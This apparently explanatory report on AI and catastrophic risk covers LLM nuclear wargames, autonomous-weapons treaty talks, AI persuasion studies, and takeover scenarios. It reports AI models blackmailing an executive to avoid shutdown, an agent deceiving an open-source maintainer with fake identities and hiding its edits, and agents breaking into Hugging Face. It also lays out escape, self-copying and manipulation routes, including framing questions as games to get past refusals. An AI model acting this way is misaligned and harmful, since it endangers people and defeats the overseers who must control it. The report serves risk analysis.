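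All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even from a calm start. The models tended to build up weapons against one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The models date from 2023, and one had not had the usual training to make it less harmful. Rivera and colleagues warn that the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results.

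*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. Two models led rival nuclear powers and chose their moves at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player affected knew it was an accident.

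The tournament had 21 games. Each model played a leader 14 times, including both sides of one game against itself. The table gives the share of those 14 times in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | 0 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
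| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. All-out war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or an alert, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

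GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six roles in games without a deadline, but in all eight of its roles in games with one. Testing it only in games without deadlines would have made it look much safer. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from theirs.

A larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 scenarios about nuclear escalation and asked them to recommend one of five actions. They varied the country the model was advising, added sentences about threats to the state's survival in some versions, and asked every question five times. Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

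Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 47 per cent of games. That accounts for much of the gap, but Payne's figure of 95 per cent is twice as high. His games also had a winner and a loser, hostility could build up during play, and players were sometimes told that their opportunity might not come again.

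The answers in the larger study were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear action in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model once therefore could not tell whether it would give the same advice again. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

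It is unclear how well any of this predicts behaviour in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused when researchers asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models in the study took part when the decision was a move in an academic game. The models may be more restrained when they treat a question as real, and it may be easy to get around that restraint by calling the question a game.

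Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same tasks as the models. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains human leaders, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He points out that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

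Models are more likely to advise officials, and Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials would follow the advice with little thought. The experiments are less relevant to flash wars, since a drone fleet bound to red lines could run on much simpler software than these models. The experiments also mostly concern nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says similar results with biological weapons would not be surprising, but this is a conjecture.

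### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments could reduce the pressure to automate by agreeing on limits. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively harmful. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, its 128 members had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules.

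Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026). Other counts differ because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists 130 supporters, and 163 states backed a UN resolution in October that called for negotiations on an instrument.

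Supporters argued that machines should not decide whom to kill. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called letting them do so a "moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. A legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the weapons interpret context poorly and could easily misidentify a target. The Red Cross also says that existing law does not adequately address their particular risks. Human rights groups fear that terrorists and repressive governments will obtain them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban would cover many of the systems that might cause a flash war.

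The United States, Russia and Israel replied that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* reports. That law already forbids attacks aimed at civilians, whatever the weapon. The United States preferred guidelines and proposed five years of talks to produce a non-binding agreement. Speaking on a different subject, its Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords". His remark expresses a common objection to arms control, that rules restrain only the states that obey them. Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiating an instrument and leaving open whether it would be legally binding.

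The convention works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and the conference had to cancel several formal meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates then weakened the text. Most had supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and the final text says only that states will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

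A group of government experts now has two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to the Turkish news site Anews. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Løvold, a critic of the outcome, thinks states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

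Even a binding treaty would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors could count drones, but a software update could let a drone that once needed a person's approval attack without it. Inspectors would therefore need to examine military software, which rivals have strong reasons to keep secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also says that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

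Countries have gone outside the convention before. In 1997, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated their own treaty. Most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Many members destroyed their stockpiles, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

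## How an AI could lead people to use these weapons

An AI system that controls no machines can send messages, write software and perhaps spend money. It cannot handle a flask or repair a drone, and an army will not follow its orders unless someone in authority has agreed. It would need people to make a biological weapon, or to build and deploy a robot force. The RAND scientist writing in Scientific American lists the ability to persuade humans to help among the things an AI would need to wipe out humanity.

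Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on persuasion and advice, and from a recent incident in which an AI agent tried to deceive a real person.

### Five routes

An AI might win people's help in several ways, which differ in how many people they involve and in who could notice.

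| Route | What the AI must have | What the person must believe | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or slanted advice to leaders in a crisis | A trusted place among their sources of information | The danger is real and there is no time to check | Sensors, allies or advisers that do not rely on the same AI |
| Payment or deception of workers | Money and a convincing identity as an employer | The task is harmless | Someone who checks on the employer or sees how the tasks fit together |
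| Threats | Damaging information, or a believable ability to do harm | The threat is real, and obeying will end it | The victim tells someone |
| Cultivation of willing believers | Long contact with people already drawn to violence | The killing is right or necessary | Relatives, informers, or the company that runs the AI |
| Honest advocacy of robot forces | A sound argument and the attention of officials | Robots will save soldiers' lives and stay under control | Tests of whom the machines obey, since the argument itself may be true |

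Misleading a leader could require the fewest people. In 2003, the United States justified its invasion of Iraq partly with the claims of a single defector, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted he had invented them. Some intelligence officers had doubted him, but Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council. An AI that summarised intelligence for a government could mislead it simply by leaving out such doubts.

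Independent evidence can expose a false warning. On 9 November 1979, training data on a computer at the US and Canadian air defence command made screens show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the readings from radar stations and satellites, which showed no missiles, and stood down. That check would have been much less reliable if one AI system had processed the readings from every sensor.

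Workers can help to kill people without knowing it. In February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. Both said that men had paid them for what they thought was a television prank. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project learned that they had been helping to build the first atomic bombs only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

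However, the scientists at the centre of the Manhattan Project knew what they were building. An AI that deceived everyone would have to rely on people who did not know the purpose of their work and so could not tell when it had failed. Novices in the Active Site trial often failed at laboratory tasks even though they knew what they were trying to do.

Threats have a different weakness. A frightened person may give in to a small demand, but a demand to help with mass murder gives them a very strong reason to go to the police or do the work badly on purpose. AI models can produce threats. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut them down.

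An AI would not need to deceive willing believers about the purpose of their work. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but police arrested him before he reached her. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. He was mentally ill, and nobody can tell whether he would have gone without the chatbot's encouragement. The chatbot had no plan of its own, but the case shows that a machine's approval can matter to someone already considering violence.

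Honest advocacy is the hardest route to guard against, because the AI can argue for a robot force without saying anything false. Robots keep soldiers out of danger, a rival may be building them, and officials might well make the same decision without the AI. The danger would come later, if the AI or whoever controlled it could command the force. This route leads more naturally to subjugation than to extinction. It is also slow, since governments take years to approve and build a new force, which would give critics time to ask who would control it.

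### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults held text conversations with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

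One version of GPT-4o, among the most persuasive models, moved opinion by about 12 points. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. But extra training aimed at persuasion could matter more. It raised the effect of one small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model from 2024. Controls on the biggest models would therefore do little to keep small groups from getting persuasive AI.

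Tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point. Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or claims that sounded like facts. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

These results did not show whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

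| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions in which they could practise against it, but they still lost by 4.1 points.

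The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The result is therefore more relevant to an official who reads an AI's briefings all day than to a meeting or a telephone call, where nobody can deliver 300 words in an instant.

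The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on another topic, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers found no effect on a new decision to donate. This fading would be a serious problem for an AI trying to keep a group of followers committed for years, though not for one that needed to mislead a leader for an hour. An AI with followers could talk to them every day, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations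 make the effect last.

### How readily people accept AI advice

An AI adviser may not need to persuade people if they trust it. Automation bias is excessive reliance on automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

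Participants changed their answers after about 23 per cent of the recommendations, and slightly more often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested. When the advice came from an AI, the chance of switching was about 20 per cent among people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent among those with a little knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. The differences are small, but they suggest that a leader who has just begun to use AI might be easier to mislead than an expert or someone with no experience of it.

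Switching was the right choice when the advice was correct, so in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) focused on wrong advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were similar in age and had also attended university. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

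The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Both percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

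Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot prove it because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. Cadets are still students, and neither study tested serving officers or the officials who advise a head of government.

A real crisis could make people either more careful or less able to check what an AI tells them. Unlike the cadets, who could look at the aircraft again, a president cannot look at a missile launch on the other side of the world. Getting information faster also leaves less time for checking it. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US forces used an AI system called Maven to bring commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

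Several people usually take part in a grave decision, but they do not judge independently if they read the same AI's summary and hear one another's opinions. This can make them more likely to all accept a false warning. If three officials judged independently and each had an 8 per cent chance of accepting a false warning, all three would accept it only about once in 2,000 times (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08).

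Telling officials to distrust AI would create a different danger, because they might then reject correct information. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and trusted their own judgement.

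### An agent that deceived a stranger

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive someone without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an account of the incident in August. AISI had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and run the test 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

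AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. The project was open source, so anyone could read its code and propose changes, but a human maintainer had to approve them. The agent created several false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

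This resembles the deception of workers, because the agent needed a person's cooperation and hid its purpose to get it. AISI found unauthorised actions in only 10 of the 122 runs, and most of these actions came from one line of activity by a single agent. The conditions were also unusual, since in some runs mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task. In other runs, it went beyond the task even though it had everything it needed.

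In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, counters that several developers' agents have now used methods that nobody authorised. He says the companies have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and still cannot do it.

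The agent may have thought that the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility for AISI by recreating the test in a fully simulated setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief about the test therefore does not fully explain the behaviour. The researchers found similar but weaker results in models from other developers.

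The incident is good evidence that an agent can start deceiving strangers because deception helps with its task, but much weaker evidence that such deception works, since one careful volunteer stopped it. However, AISI notes that in several cases the agent was only narrowly stopped, and that this depended on human vigilance because no technical barrier was in place that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

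### From a donation to mass killing

Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, but people who help to kill others could lose their freedom or their lives. Most people also have strong moral objections to killing, and none of the experiments tested whether an AI could overcome them.

Changing someone's mind is different from getting them to act, even when the action is small. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the second, people who had talked to the AI about the petition were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to it about something else. But the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted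 mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did.

If the same pattern held for violence, an AI would have far more success inciting people who already wanted mass death than converting anyone else. Such people are rare, and fewer still have the skills to make a biological weapon. But violence is much more extreme than petitioning, so the pattern may not hold.

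In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a broader reason for doubt, arguing that people are much harder to fool than we tend to think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and cares about their interests. They are most careful when a mistake would seriously harm them. Propaganda therefore works mainly on people who already agree with it, and many false beliefs spread widely only because they have little effect on what people do. In 2016, for example, large numbers of Americans said they believed that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive, but hardly any of them acted on it.

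One man did go to the pizzeria and fire a rifle inside, though he hurt nobody. Mercier's argument explains why the other believers stayed at home. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI could talk whole populations into violence, but it is less reassuring if the AI needs only a few people. Fraudsters also regularly persuade people to hand over their life savings, so high stakes do not always keep people from being fooled.

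Mercier wrote before today's chatbots existed, and they may weaken the defences he describes. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants felt the persuader had lied. But those participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, so Mercier would expect them to be less careful than someone whose life depended on the answer.

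Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person involved has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a plot before it succeeds. A plot of three people would stay secret 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), and a plot of 30 people 21 per cent of the time. A plot of 300 people would almost certainly be exposed. Workers who did not know the purpose of their work would be less likely to expose the plot, but they might still notice something odd.

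The Soviet biological programme shows that this calculation can fail, since it stayed largely hidden for years despite its huge staff. The Soviet state could reward its scientists and punish those who talked. An AI acting alone would not have that authority, but one that had gained a government's trust might be able to use that government's secrecy.

Those who take the danger seriously reply that an AI could approach far more people than any human recruiter could. If it approached a million people and one in 100,000 agreed, it would have ten helpers. But if one in 1,000 of those who refused reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 1,000 reports. They might dismiss many of them as spam or fraud, so the outcome would depend on whether anybody connected them. An AI that approached only a few carefully chosen people would leave fewer witnesses but would have to be much more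 persuasive.

An AI could avoid having to recruit people by misleading a single leader. The leader might need to believe a false report of an enemy attack for only an hour, and would not need to want mass death or know that an AI was involved. However, the leader could use only existing weapons in that hour, so the government would already need a biological arsenal or a large robot force, which it might have built because of rivalry or an AI's honest advice. Human subordinates could also question an order to attack, as Soviet officers did in 1991, whereas a robot force might carry it out at once.

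If the deception was discovered after an hour, the leader might still be able to call off the robots. A contagious disease would already be spreading, though it would cause extinction only if it also reached isolated communities.

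## How an AI could use both weapons itself

Popular accounts of a rogue AI describe a system that escapes oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and then attacks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists biological weapons and a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure among the methods such a system could use. However, the AI would need much of that infrastructure itself, because it runs on chips in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts.

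### The problem of order

A disease that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would also end the AI, unless machines could already do their work. Without operators, repair crews and fuel deliveries, most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks. A robot attack would have the same problem, because people supply, charge and repair today's robots.

An AI that did not value its own survival might attack even if its data centres would fail afterwards. But once they failed, it could not look for survivors, and isolated communities would have a good chance of outliving it. To kill everyone, an AI would probably have to keep working after most people were dead.

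In most scenarios, therefore, an AI first uses robots as workers and later attacks people with disease or force. It could also begin with an attack that left enough people alive to do the work it needed, or rule people and make them work until it had machines to replace them. Either approach would postpone extinction until the machines were ready.

With a robot workforce, an AI could use each weapon to make up for the other's weaknesses. Suppose a disease left 20 million people alive, as in the earlier example with an R0 of 6. If each drone had a 25 per cent chance of killing its target, reducing the survivors to 80,000 would take about 380 million drones, compared with about 330 billion without the disease. The true figure would be higher, because the people who escaped the disease would often be the hardest to find.

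### Three accounts of a takeover

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes, without defending the premise there, that AI systems with human-like planning and research abilities work together to overthrow humanity, and he asks whether they could win.

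His argument rests on numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 computing operations for training and 10^14 per second for running each copy:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

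In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies use these AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow, but they also acquire at least one "AI headquarters", a place where people cannot easily shut them down. Human allies might buy or rent it for them, or the AIs might take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could make money, build robots and develop weapons until they were strong enough to attack. If only a few AIs existed, one might break into enough servers to copy itself and start the same process.

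Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. This rebuts the view that a system without a body must be harmless, but it leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that they would at first depend on human infrastructure such as power stations, whereas people on another planet would have their own. He also defines defeat broadly, as people being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, so his argument supports the possibility of subjugation at least as much as that of extinction.

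In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, an American AI company finds signs that its best system is misaligned but keeps using it for fear of falling behind China. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it and wins the government's trust. Both countries let AI direct the rapid construction of robots and factories, and their AI systems arrange a treaty that secretly serves the AIs. The AI waits until robots can run the economy before it releases a disease that kills almost everyone, and drones kill most of the survivors. In another ending, the company slows down and humanity survives.

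Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, reverse part of this order in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their fictional AI escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that kills many people but leaves society working. The survivors rely on AI for treatments and use robots to replace lost workers. Later the AI makes itself far more intelligent and invents technology that lets it operate without people. Humans die as it converts the Earth to its own uses.

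| | Karnofsky | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the AI | Similar to skilled people, but in enormous numbers | Far beyond people | Limited at first, later far beyond people |
| Why people give it physical power | Profit | Rivalry between the United States and China | Need for help after a pandemic |
| Role of disease | One possible weapon among several | Kills nearly everyone after robots can replace them | Weakens society and increases its reliance on AI |
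| Assumption most open to doubt | AIs belonging to different owners unite against people | Two governments keep trusting AI while it builds a robot economy | The AI invents technology that needs no human industry |

Yudkowsky and Soares present their plot as one illustration and do not expect events to follow it. They compare the situation to chess against a much stronger program, where an amateur can predict that he will lose but not how. But chess starts with equal pieces, and a weaker player who starts with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one. Humanity would start with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations. The comparison is stronger if people have already handed control of these to AI, and in all three accounts they hand over much of it.

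A researcher quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* treats *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares as examples of a quick takeover by a rogue AI. The researcher also considers a slower route, in which people gradually lose power and eventually die out. That route could avoid the problem of order, because machines would replace people before anyone died.

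### RAND's study

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist whose article earlier sections cite, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether AI could kill everyone. RAND published their study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they left aside whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

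They examined three threats.

Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few to hit everybody or irradiate all the farmland. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The RAND study called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, but found it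 unclear how AI would help cause it.

**Disease.** The team considered disease a plausible extinction threat, but an immensely difficult one to carry out. Even if AI helped to spread a highly lethal combination of pathogens quickly, the AI would still have to infect isolated communities or kill them some other way while the people who maintained it were dying. The team expected that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". They could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, and did not rule it out.

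The Sociable also quotes the study on combined attacks. A disease might not have to stay more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons struck the remaining population centres, and a much smaller humanity would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Assessing threats one at a time may therefore underestimate the danger.

In every scenario, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

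- An aim of causing extinction.
- Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- The ability to survive and keep operating without people.

They thought an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, and that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But they thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most dangerous greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and funding research on AI safety.

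The hypothesis sets a high bar, since a scenario could be a serious danger without being conclusive. The study also covered three methods chosen in advance. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI need not choose any of them.

The Observatory's more important objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. In May 1940, German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

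The example shows that a conqueror needs to kill only a small share of a population, but Germany also had an army in the country when it bombed the city. An AI would need an equivalent, probably a robot force or people who obeyed it. Once the AI was in control, isolated communities would be easier to deal with because it could spend years looking for them. It would still need machines that could do human work before it could kill its last workers.

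### How fast robots could replace workers

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for very rapid growth in physical production once AI can do human work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, they expect this growth to happen in stages. AI first directs human workers more efficiently, which they think could raise output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robots and factories together copy themselves about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

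Today, a company that builds another factory also has to find people to work in it, and factories can't make people. If robots did the work, an economy could produce its own workforce and put most of its output into further growth. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly such an economy's industries could together make more of themselves with existing production methods. The estimate uses official US tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, steelmakers buy ore and electricity, and power stations buy steel.

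His more detailed calculation, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a growth rate of 0.788 a year when factories run as intensively as they would in a national emergency. For continuous growth, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the growth rate:

0.693 ÷ 0.788 = 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months

The robots themselves hardly slow this down. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much and factories ran at today's pace, output would double in just over two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* assumes production methods can change and estimates doubling times of four to eight months.

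Several things could slow growth.

- **Consumption.** If half of output went to people's needs, Binder expects production to double every 20 months.
- **Construction.** Factories take time to build, but he still expects doubling times well under two years.
- **Energy.** *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the world's oil, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.
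- **Minerals.** Miners would have to use poorer ores, but mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so higher costs would have little effect.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which today's economy lacks. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in another two. All of this also depends on AI that can do the work people do, which he says current systems are not close to doing.

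In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examine existing factories and parts, and estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit output to about 500,000 a year. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. This forecast assumes that people run the expansion, and leaves out robots building robots.

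Suppose 10 million capable robots exist in the early 2030s, and an AI needs machines to do the physical work of a billion people. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. A robot running nonstop would work 8,760 hours, the hours of about 4.4 people, so the AI would need about 228 million robots. That is 22.8 times the starting number, or about 4.5 doublings. If the work of 100 million people were enough, the AI would need about 23 million robots, or 1.2 doublings.

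| Time for the number of robots to double | Years to replace 100 million workers | Years to replace a billion workers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 9.0 |

The worker numbers are invented, since nobody knows how small an economy could keep an advanced AI running. The example assumes that robots rarely break down and can do every job, and it leaves out the years needed to reach the first 10 million. Even so, if the doubling times are roughly right, an AI might depend on people for years instead of generations.

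### The four requirements in 2026

An incident in July 2026 bears on three of RAND's four requirements. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably caused it. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

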